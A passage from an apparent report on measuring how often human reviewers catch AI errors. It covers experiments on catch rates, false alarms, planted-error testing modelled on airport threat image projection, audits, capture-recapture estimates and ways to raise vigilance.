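In some conditions, the AI made only one kind of error. As its accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, people caught 78%, 74% and 64% of the errors when all were false boxes, and 48%, 43% and 37% when all were missed Ts. The effect of accuracy was not statistically significant.

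Participants differed widely in how many errors they caught. Among those who saw only false boxes, five of roughly 30 accepted all or nearly all of them when the AI was 70% accurate, and 11 of roughly 30 did so when it was 90% accurate. Much of the fall in the average catch rate therefore came from a few more people giving up on checking, while most still caught nearly everything. If a company's reviewers behave like this, few of them will have a catch rate near the average, and how many errors get through will depend on who reviews them.

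The mix of errors also mattered. When two thirds of the errors were missed Ts, the share of them that people caught fell from 46% to 26% as the AI's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. When two thirds were false boxes, the share of them that people caught rose from 58% to 89%. Matzen and colleagues suggest that easily noticed errors keep people alert to the others. The eye-tracking experiment on quitting thresholds gives reason to expect the opposite, since people who found targets quickly also gave up sooner when there was nothing to find. A manager therefore can't assume that a few obvious mistakes will make a clerk more or less careful with the subtle ones.

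The last two experiments reused the error rates of the main one but added instructions about which images or errors mattered most. In one, people caught fewer false boxes when the AI was 70% accurate than when it was 80% or 90% accurate, the reverse of the expected effect. The AI's accuracy did not significantly affect how many missed Ts people caught in either experiment. People told to look out for the AI's errors caught more of them than people told only to classify every image accurately.

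Together, these experiments support a modest fall in the catch rate among careful workers as the AI's error rate drops from 30% to 10%. They don't show that this happens with every group or every mix of errors. Sorting images of letters takes seconds and requires no specialist knowledge, so the fall may be larger or smaller for someone checking contracts or code.

### An AI that gets worse

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the physicians used the AI, the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

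In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, so a physician could be right only by disagreeing with it. The 58% is therefore the share of the AI's errors that the physicians corrected. The 81% in the first block can't be turned into a catch rate, because it is consistent with physicians who caught none of the AI's errors and rejected 10% of its correct answers, or with physicians who caught every error and rejected 21%.

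Even a catch rate for every block would not directly show how often reviewers catch rare errors. The error rate started at 10% and then rose, whereas an upgrade to a payment system might lower the error rate from 5% to 1%. The errors in the last block also differed in kind, because the researchers deliberately made the sounds and visual cues disagree.

The trial is better evidence about whether reviewers notice that a system has deteriorated. Only six of the 48 physicians reported this without being asked, and only 18 did when asked directly. A company that installs a faulty update therefore shouldn't count on its clerks to report the problem. Neely notes, however, that the AI in the trial failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice, that the trial tested a single diagnostic skill, and that 38% of the participants were still in training.

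Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to stop people from simply adopting that answer. It did not improve their performance. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. In a trial of this size, that gap is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but a company has no reason to assume from this result that deciding first helps.

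### Catch rates measured at one error rate

A person who can't check an answer directly may try questioning the AI about it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then discussed each question with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI. They knew it was usually, but not always, right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly one of each person's four wrong.

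Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, or 37.5%. Even that overstates how many errors they caught by checking, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation, leaving no error to catch. In another 12, the person entered an answer by mistake, used an outside source, already knew the answer, or learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

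Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the arguments made them better at telling when the model was wrong. In signal detection terms, the arguments may have changed how readily people accepted the model's answer without improving their d′.

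Searching online doesn't always help people catch errors either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people searched online to check long answers from GPT-4, a later model, and became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong.

Reviewing AI agents is a different problem because an agent works through many steps and records them all. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people spot errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions. The reviewers worked at a large technology company and had used AI agents before. The errors came from real runs of the agent, so they were more realistic than invented ones.

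In the largest comparison, 12 people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. They could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per answer. For half of the answers, they saw the agent's ordinary record of its steps. For the others, the researchers added a checklist showing what the task required, what the agent had assumed and where the evidence was. The published accuracy figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display.

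The checklist helped people find errors faster. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 without the checklist. A company that judged a new review screen by its reviewers' speed or confidence would have considered this one a success.

In an earlier test with 12 people, two thirds of the answers were wrong. Reviewers caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist. Each format was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the later comparison, many reviewers who accepted a wrong answer had checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshots,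 but missed an error elsewhere.

An agent may also leave something out, and earlier sections suggested that omissions are especially hard to catch because there is nothing on the screen to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits of medical notes written by AI. But it also cites an experiment by Biro and others in which physicians looking for planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. Physicians may know what a note should contain, so they can notice a gap even when the text reads smoothly. A reviewer without that knowledge might do worse.

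### Rejecting answers that were right

People who review AI can do harm by overruling it when it is right. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study gave the right answer 71% of the time after talking to the model, compared with 75% for the model alone. Out of every 100 questions, they corrected about nine of the model's 25 wrong answers but ended up with the wrong answer to about 13 of the 75 it had got right.

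The same thing happens in other kinds of work. *Beyond AI advice*, which supplied one of the signal detection models described earlier, reanalyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, looking for fake videos and judging whether news headlines were true. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

When people initially disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right (they adopted its correct answer only 34% of the time). These rates give a d′ of about 0.43, so people could barely tell good advice from bad.

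These averages give a rough catch rate if we assume people never changed their minds when the AI agreed with them. In 100 cases, the AI would be wrong 23 times. People would disagree with it in about 13 of those cases and keep their own answer in ten, a catch rate of about 45%. But they would also reject its answer in about 14 of the 77 cases where it was right, so they would finish with more wrong answers than the AI alone.

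In one of the datasets, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51% of the time on their own, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better to take its advice more often. In the experiments with fact-checkers and face recognition, people also tended to overrule an AI that was usually right.

Recchia and colleagues' participants rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers, as did the people in the ten datasets. The payments clerk probably wouldn't reject so many correct drafts, because the clerk can settle most doubts by checking the invoice. False alarms were much rarer in the tasks where people could check an answer against evidence in front of them. Matzen and colleagues' participants rejected about 1% of correct answers when the AI was 50% accurate, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' reviewers seem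 to have rejected only two of 48.

### Putting the catch rates side by side

The table gives the main results from these experiments. "Caught" means the person either called a wrong output wrong or gave the right answer despite the AI's error.

| Study | Task | Reviewers | AI error rate | Did it vary? | Feedback on answers | Share of AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matzen and colleagues, main experiment | Finding a T | 208 experienced online workers | 5% to 50% | Yes, between groups | None | 89–97% of false boxes and 52–67% of missed Ts, at error rates of 10–30% |
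| Matzen and colleagues, one kind of error at a time | Finding a T | Online workers, about 30 per group | 10% to 30% | Yes, between groups | None | 64–78% of false boxes or 37–48% of missed Ts |
| Heart-sound trial described by Neely | Classifying heart sounds | 48 physicians | 10% to 100% | Yes, rising over time | Not stated | 58% at an error rate of 100% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Law, medicine and grammar questions | 192 online participants | 25% | No | None described | 38% |
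| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three summaries | Checking a web agent's answers | 12 technology workers | 67% | No | None described | 39–65% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final comparison | Checking a web agent's answers | 12 technology workers | 50% | No | None described | 54% |
| *Beyond AI advice* | Ten datasets, including diagnosis and fake reviews | 1,229 people | 23% on average | Not as an experiment | In some datasets | About 45% |

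The catch rates in these rows can't be extrapolated to a 1% error rate, because some of the tasks were much easier to check than others. Someone can check a box around a letter by looking at it, but most people can't check an answer about the law of evidence without studying the subject. People caught 89% of false boxes when a tenth were false and 38% of wrong answers when a quarter were wrong, so a line through the results might wrongly suggest that people do better when errors are rare.

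A company looking for a starting figure should therefore first look for a study whose reviewers could check the output the way its own reviewers can, and only then for one with a similar industry or error rate. A wrong sum on a payment draft is like a false box, because the evidence is right beside it. A wrong conclusion at the end of a long research report is more like the web agent's errors, roughly half of which got through even though the reviewers knew they were being tested and had several minutes for each answer. The experts in the *EduPanel* test did about as badly.

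Even a closely matched study gives the catch rate only at the error rate in its experiment. The company still has to adjust that catch rate for how rare its own errors are, and only the letter experiments in the table give direct guidance on how much.

### Approval and revert rates

Organisations often already have records of how many AI outputs their staff approve. As the payments example showed, an approval rate alone doesn't give a catch rate. But if the organisation also knows the error rate, it can calculate the highest catch rate its reviewers could have:

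highest possible catch rate = share of outputs rejected ÷ error rate.

Suppose an AI agent asks a person's permission before each important action, and the person approves 98% of 1,000 requests. If 10% of the actions were wrong, the person caught at most 20 of the 100 errors, or 20%. A high approval rate can therefore prove that review is poor, but not that it is good. If the approval rate rises after an upgrade, the agent may be making fewer mistakes or the person may be checking less.

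People also approve things for reasons that a log doesn't show. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study saw that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website to look up ticket prices and said "I'm just gonna trust it". Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five were enough. In a log, both approvals would look the same as one from someone who had checked carefully and found nothing wrong. Some participants also changed what they wanted once they saw the results, so a request for changes isn't always evidence of an error.

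Software teams can also count reverts, which are changes that programmers undo after adding them to the product. Programmers can revert a faulty change only after someone discovers the fault, so the revert rate depends on the AI's error rate, the reviewers' catch rate and the share of escaped faults that people find afterwards. A steady revert rate therefore does not by itself show that reviewers are coping as AI produces more code.

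In this made-up example, a team doubles the number of changes its AI submits each month. The last three rows show different possible outcomes.

| | Changes submitted | Faulty | Caught in review | Faulty changes that escape | Found later and reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| After, with nothing else changed | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20 |
| After, with better AI and weaker review | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
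| After, with weaker review and fewer faults found later | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 20 |

Programmers revert 1% of the submitted changes in every row. Reviewers catch 80% of faulty changes in the first two rows, 50% in the third and 60% in the fourth. In the last row, four times as many faulty changes get through as before, but the revert rate stays the same because people find only a quarter of them instead of half. This could easily happen if programmers who have less time to review new code also have less time to investigate problems in old code.

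Even in the second row, where review is as good as ever, twice as many faulty changes reach the product.

### Error rates that nobody has tested

The lowest AI error rate among the experiments in the table is 5%, in the letter task. Each person in that group saw only two false boxes and two unmarked Ts. One of the face recognition experiments had a lower rate, 2.4%, but its researchers did not vary it. None of these experiments shows how the catch rate changes when the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%, for people reviewing text, code or payments.

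Rare AI errors, like very rare search targets, are hard to study mainly because it takes so long to show people enough of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants needed nearly four minutes for each of the agent's answers, so at a 1% error rate each person would have needed about 130 hours to see 20 errors. Short experiments also can't show how approving good drafts every day for a year affects a reviewer.

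Some AI products still make errors often enough for the existing experiments to apply. Fox and colleagues cite their own audit of three AI systems that write notes of medical consultations, in which 31% of 565 notes contained at least one verified failure. Two of the systems described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. Errors in these notes aren't yet rare, so for a doctor reviewing them, the results at error rates between 25% and 50% are a more relevant guide than any forecast for an error rate of 1%.

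The letter experiments also kept the errors equally hard to catch as the AI improved, but the errors left after a real upgrade may be harder. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped because they had some knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models' knowledge grows. A reviewer who used to catch errors by recognising wrong facts may then have to find them by checking sources or redoing the work.

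## Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The experiments on people reviewing AI used error rates above 2%, so a company whose system errs less often than that has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate. It can plant errors in the drafts they review and count how many they catch. Because it knows how many it planted, it can calculate the rate without searching thousands of approved drafts for missed errors.

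### Choosing the errors

The company should first list the kinds of error that could do real harm, such as wrong sums and wrong account numbers. It should measure the catch rate for each kind separately, because reviewers can have a high overall catch rate and still miss every error of one kind. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test of automated graders on records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. One grader detected 91% of the planted faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

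Suppose the company plants 30 wrong sums and 30 wrong account numbers, and the payments clerk catches 27 of the sums (90%) and 18 of the account numbers (60%). The clerk's catch rate for all the planted errors is 75%. But if 80% of the AI system's real errors are wrong sums and the rest are wrong account numbers, weighting each rate by how often that kind of error occurs gives a catch rate of 84% for real errors.

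The easiest source of realistic errors is the log of errors reviewers have already caught, but those are probably easier to catch than average. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared bugs that people had already caught in AI-written code with subtle bugs that contractors had inserted. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, but less like the AI's natural errors. The researchers had asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. A test built from past catches will probably overstate the catch rate, and one built from errors designed to fool people may understate it. A thorough audit of an old batch of drafts is a fairer source because it finds errors that reviewers missed as well as ones they caught.

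If there aren't enough real examples, someone has to write new ones that imitate the AI's mistakes. People's typical mistakes are a poor guide, because *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports that bugs in AI-written code generally differ from those in code written by people. A language model can write the errors, but *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares ways of planting faults in cloud software, warns that the model may change several things at once or replace too much of the original. The company should ask the model for one change per draft and confirm that the rest is untouched.

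Even a single change can have side effects that make it easy to spot. In Lijo's experiment, some of the planted errors replaced one company's figure with another's, which left the copied figure in the draft twice. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

To check for such clues, the company can mix planted errors with real ones and ask a colleague to pick out the planted ones. McAleese's team ran a similar check by training AI models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, though larger ones did better.

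### Planting, removing and scoring

Reviewers may know that the company tests them, but they shouldn't know when, or which drafts are tests. The company should scatter the drafts with planted errors at random through the ordinary work, because a reviewer who found ten in one morning would suspect a test.

Planted errors should not be able to do harm. The payment software should block a planted draft even if the clerk approves it, then process the correct version so the supplier still gets paid. As a second safeguard, the wrong account numbers can belong to the company. Where a reviewer's approval takes effect immediately, as when an AI agent needs permission to delete a file, the test has to run on a copy of the system.

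The company should also wait until the test is over before telling the clerk the results, since feedback can change how readily people object.

To count a returned draft as a catch, the company needs to know why the clerk sent it back. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a study of automated checks on research claims, scores AI judges separately on identifying the planted fault and on reaching the right verdict, because a judge can reject a faulty claim for some other reason. The two scores can rank judges differently. On the cases that both completed, a judge with a calculator found 318 of 484 planted faults and a judge without one found 307, but the judge with the calculator reached fewer correct verdicts (383 against 415).

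*EngTrace* (2025) uses a stricter rule. It showed AI judges each altered step of an engineering solution and, separately, the original step, and counted a catch only if the judge flagged the altered version but not the original. Otherwise a judge could get credit for objecting to a step it would have objected to anyway. A company can do the same with people by giving the correct version to a different clerk.

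Measuring the false alarm rate takes little extra work, because someone has to look at each returned draft anyway. The rate can be high even when the catch rate is excellent. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), an AI reviewer found nearly all the defects planted in diagrams of arguments but also objected to the structure of 11 of 112 correct diagrams. The researchers had to check the objections before counting them. Of 261 objections, 218 were about values they had filled in mechanically, and most of those 218 were justified.

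### How airports do it

Airports have the best-established system of this kind, called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few projected threats.

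In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who found more of the projected images also tended to find more of the real items. An earlier study they cite found this link in one dataset but not in another.

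However, the screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79% on average) than of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who finds 90% of projected images will also find 90% of real threats. The data are therefore better for comparing screeners or years than for estimating how many weapons get through.

Some of the projected images are probably too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of them were. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because the item seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the item was projected onto loose belongings in a tray, but 8% when it was projected into a bag.

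Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied found a growing share of the projected images over the four years. The researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had got better or had come to recognise the images. The airport drew on two collections of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of them each year. A company that reuses a few dozen planted errors should expect its reviewers to recognise them much sooner.

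Airports also use the results to judge individual screeners, which takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 while the screeners were finding fewer than 90% of them. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has a reliability of

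k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r],

so 200 images would give about 0.82. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. By the last half-year, when most screeners found nearly everything, reaching 0.8 took 324 images.

At five planted errors per 1,000 drafts, a single clerk would have to review 40,000 drafts to see 200 of them. Most companies will therefore learn more from their reviewers' pooled results than from individual scores. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends that airports that want to judge individual screeners aggregate the data until the sample is large enough for statistical analysis, and use a large and representative collection of images.

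### How many errors to plant

If the clerk catches 45 of 60 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval that works well for small samples. With n planted errors and a measured catch rate of p, the interval is

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n).

The last column of this table shows how many drafts the company would have to audit to find as many natural errors at a 0.5% error rate.

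| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Drafts to audit for as many natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% | 4,000 |
| 60 | 45 | 63% to 84% | 12,000 |
| 240 | 180 | 69% to 80% | 48,000 |

An audit of 12,000 drafts at ten minutes each would take 2,000 hours. The company needs about four times as many errors, natural or planted, to halve the width of the interval. Even a clerk who catches all 60 planted errors could have a true catch rate as low as 94%.

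Testing whether the catch rate has fallen takes more planted errors than measuring it once. The company would need to plant about 145 errors before the AI upgrade and another 145 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 90% to 78% that signal detection theory predicted for the clerk.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent, which they aren't when some reviewers check everything and others approve nearly everything, as in the letter-marking experiments. If each reviewer gets m planted errors and the correlation between any two of that reviewer's results is ρ, the company should divide the total number of planted errors by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ before using the formula. With six reviewers, ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the 60 planted errors provide only as much information as about 21 independent ones. The interval is then nearly as wide as in the first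 row of the table.

### Planting raises the error rate

Planting errors makes errors more common, and reviewers may respond by catching a larger share of them. If 1,000 drafts contain five natural errors and the company adds 60 wrong drafts, the error rate that the clerk meets rises from 0.5% to about 6%. If the clerk does better as a result, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate in ordinary work, though the improvement might be a reason to keep planting errors.

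The test can also change how people handle real cases. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found that people labelling cell images missed fewer real targets when more of the test images contained a target.

The table shows how large the distortion could be for the payments clerk, assuming the clerk has the same d′ and the same weighting of misses against false alarms as before, and adjusts fully to the error rate. Under these assumptions, the clerk would catch 72% of errors in ordinary work at a 0.5% error rate.

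| Drafts over which the company spreads 60 planted errors | Error rate the clerk meets | Expected catch rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 91% |
| 12,000 | 1% | 78% |
| 60,000 | 0.6% | 74% |

A company that used the result from the first row would expect reviewers to miss four or five errors per 10,000 drafts, when the real number is about 14. The distortion may be smaller, since people usually adjust less than they should according to the theory, but the company can't know that in advance.

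One answer is to plant errors sparsely over a long time, as in the last row. This needs no extra auditing and little attention, but it is slow. If the company processes 10,000 drafts every three months, 60,000 drafts take a year and a half, and by then the company may have replaced the AI system. The middle row is a reasonable compromise for many companies. It takes as many drafts as waiting for 60 natural errors would, but nobody has to audit them.

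Another option is to test reviewers at two or three error rates and extend the trend down to the real rate. Suppose the company plants 60 errors at each of three total error rates, 6%, 3% and 1.5%, which takes about 9,400 drafts. The theory predicts catch rates of 91%, 87% and 82%. Fitting a straight line to these catch rates against the logarithm of the error rate gives 75% at the real error rate of 0.5%, close to the true 72%. But with 60 errors at each rate, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere between about 57% and 92%. Extending the line magnifies the uncertainty in the points, so these 180 planted errors give a less precise estimate than 60 planted at nearly the real rate.

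Extrapolation is also risky because reviewers may behave differently below the lowest error rate tested. In Lijo's model, the same kind of line through the clerk's catch rates at error rates of 5% and 1% would predict a catch rate of 33% at an error rate of 0.5%, but at that error rate the clerk doesn't check at all and catches nothing. If the company has to extrapolate, it should report the catch rate at the lowest tested error rate separately and treat the extrapolated figures as a guess.

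The errors planted at each rate need to be equally hard to catch. Different reviewers should also go through the rates in different orders, because otherwise the effect of practice could be mistaken for an effect of rarity.

### Auditing approved drafts

The company can avoid the distortion altogether by planting no errors and having someone carefully recheck a random sample of the drafts the clerk approved. The glassworks did this. Rechecking shows how many errors get past the clerk, which is often what the company most wants to know, but it gives a poor estimate of the catch rate when errors are rare.

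At a 0.5% error rate and a 72% catch rate, the clerk catches 36 of the 50 wrong drafts in 10,000 and approves the other 14 along with about 9,900 correct ones. An auditor would have to recheck about 710 approved drafts to find one error. If the company audits 1,000 and finds one error, its best estimate is that about ten escaped, which would make the catch rate 78%. But the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 40% to 99%. The audit does show that probably fewer than 0.6% of approved drafts are wrong, which may be all a manager needs.

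The audit will also miss errors if the auditor works the same way as the reviewer. In the clinical study, a rule-based program checked each step of 587 runs that the original grader had accepted and flagged nine. In all nine, the AI agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify that decision. The grader had also missed every planted error of much the same kind, so the planted errors had revealed a real weakness.

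McAleese and colleagues had people recheck ChatGPT answers that a first person had rated "flawless". Without help, a second person gave a poor rating to only 6% of them. When an AI critic had reported a problem and people could read its criticism, they gave a poor rating to 24%. Part of that difference is because the critic picked out the more doubtful answers, but an auditor who gives each draft a quick second look will probably still report too few errors.

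Auditors find more errors per hour if they recheck only the approved drafts that an AI checker flags as suspicious, but the company still needs a random sample of the rest. If auditors recheck 500 of the roughly 9,700 drafts that the checker passed and find nothing wrong, those 9,700 could still contain nearly 60 errors.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

If two people independently review the same drafts, the company can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked.

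Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30 errors, so the first reviewer's catch rate is about 80%. The second found 24 of the first's 40, or 60%. The estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50.

Together the two reviewers found 46 different errors, so about four remain. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be as high as 55 even if the method's assumptions hold.

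This method needs no planted errors, and somebody has to verify only the drafts that at least one reviewer flagged. But a second person must review everything, including what the first approved, without seeing the first person's decisions. At a 0.5% error rate, the company would need 10,000 drafts, each reviewed twice, to have about 50 errors.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no less likely to catch an error because the first missed it. If both reviewers compare drafts only with invoices, neither will notice an account number that is wrong on the invoice itself. If there are 20 such errors in addition to the estimated 50, the two lists stay the same, but the true catch rates are 57% and 43%, not 80% and 60%.

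The estimated catch rate can be too high even if every error has some chance of being caught. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, of which each reviewer catches 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which each catches 10%. Each reviewer finds 50 of the 100 errors, and about 41 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 61 errors and a catch rate of 82%, although the true rate is 50%. Estimating the rate separately for easy and hard kinds of error would help, if the company can tell them apart. Rarity may make the problem worse, since Epping and colleagues found that it makes different people more likely to miss the same cases.

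Reviewers who work in different ways are less likely to share blind spots. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, gave five AI models the same instructions for reviewing 150 code changes, and in 19 of the changes none of the models found anything. In the clinical study, three different methods together caught every planted fault. A company might ask one person to compare drafts with invoices and another to check account numbers against its supplier records. But if they check entirely different things, their lists will overlap too little, and the formula will overestimate the number of errors and underestimate both reviewers' catch rates.

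### Signs of a bad measurement

Anyone judging another organisation's catch rate should first ask how the planted errors compare with real ones. Kumar and colleagues scored AI models on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that were right. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The typical code change was five lines long when the bug was planted and 117 when it was real, and the models did much worse on long changes of any kind. The researchers also located the real bugs automatically, so they may have marked some correct reports as wrong. Still, a catch rate measured on short, tidy examples could greatly overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch in a 40-page contract.

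Reviewers may also recognise the tests. One sign is that the catch rate rises as the organisation reuses its planted errors but falls again when it writes new ones. Another is that reviewers spend longer on planted drafts than on others, even before they find the error. Reviewers may relax once they think the test is over. Buser and colleagues mention that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe after a software message that it contains no projected threat.

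A catch rate reported without a false alarm rate could come from a reviewer who objects to almost everything. Sometimes the false alarm rate is missing because nobody recorded why reviewers objected. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate one because their data gave only total counts of the other bags that screeners had rejected, many of them for breaking the rules on liquids.

The worst measurements come from organisations that audit only the drafts their reviewers flagged. At a 0.5% error rate, the payments clerk would send back about 65 drafts in 10,000, of which 36 would be wrong. An audit of those 65 would show that the clerk was right to flag slightly more than half of them, but it would not include the 14 wrong payments that the clerk approved.

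## Raising the catch rate or replacing the review

A company that measures a low catch rate can try to raise it or protect itself another way. The remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. If they have become reluctant to object, the company can change what they expect to find. If they stop reading too early, it has to get them to look longer or in better places. If the invoice doesn't show the error, they need other information, such as the supplier's records.

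### Showing reviewers more errors

Wolfe and others tried seven changes in 2007, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked: bursts of frequent targets with feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the experiment's design. People searched X-rays of 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. Ten times along the way, they searched 40 extra bags, half of them with a target, and got feedback on their answers. They missed no larger a share of the targets in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. But they also raised more false alarms, so their d′ stayed about the same, and the bursts gave them 40% more bags to search.

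*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports some success with another of the seven changes. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that was in 1%.

In later tests, bursts also made cytologists and airport officers more willing to report a target and raised their d′. The effect fades within a few dozen images, so a company would have to repeat the bursts throughout the day.

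Scattering the extra errors through the ordinary work seems to help about as much as grouping them in one block. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a T among similar shapes in 250 displays, of which 10% contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised the share of rare Ts the students found, whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered at random. The students took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T.

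The benefit was limited to the kind of target the researchers added. When 67 people looked for both Ts and Os, and the extra displays contained only one of the two letters, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. In a version with eye tracking, people found 76% of the rare letters instead of 68%. They looked at about as many shapes as before but started with those that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays. A company that plants only wrong sums therefore shouldn't expect its clerk to catch more wrong account numbers.

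Planting errors can also slow reviewers down a lot. The volunteers in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* knew that the researchers had added targets, which raised the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that a display had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without the added targets.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how many false alarms planted errors would add. At a 1% error rate, it predicts that the payments clerk will catch 78% of errors. Adding about 420 planted errors to 10,000 drafts would raise the error rate the clerk sees back to 5% and the catch rate back to 90%. The clerk would then catch 12 more of the 100 real errors but send back about 145 more correct drafts. This is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 12 times as much harm as a false alarm, even before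 counting the work of making and reviewing the planted errors.

### Changing the feedback

Many companies already train and score their reviewers on examples with known answers. Epping and colleagues tested whether changing the mix of those examples would reduce misses in the real work. They ran their field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images.

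The participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a blast cell. Two thirds of the pictures were ordinary work without feedback, and 20% of these showed a blast cell. They received feedback on the other third, of which 20% showed a blast cell for some people and 50% for others.

When 20% of the feedback pictures showed blast cells, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the ordinary work and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blast cells but raised more false alarms. The ordinary work was the same in both conditions, so a company could get this effect without planting errors in the drafts themselves.

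The researchers also asked some people for a probability instead of a yes or no. When 20% of the feedback pictures showed a blast cell, combining nine yes-or-no answers per picture gave a miss rate of 28%, while averaging nine probabilities gave a much lower rate. A reviewer who reports a 30% chance that a draft is wrong gives the company information that an approval would leave out.

Probabilities can also be corrected afterwards with the formula

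ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] = α × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β,

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. The researchers chose α and β to fit the pictures with known answers. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for example, the correction triples the odds and turns 36% into 63%.

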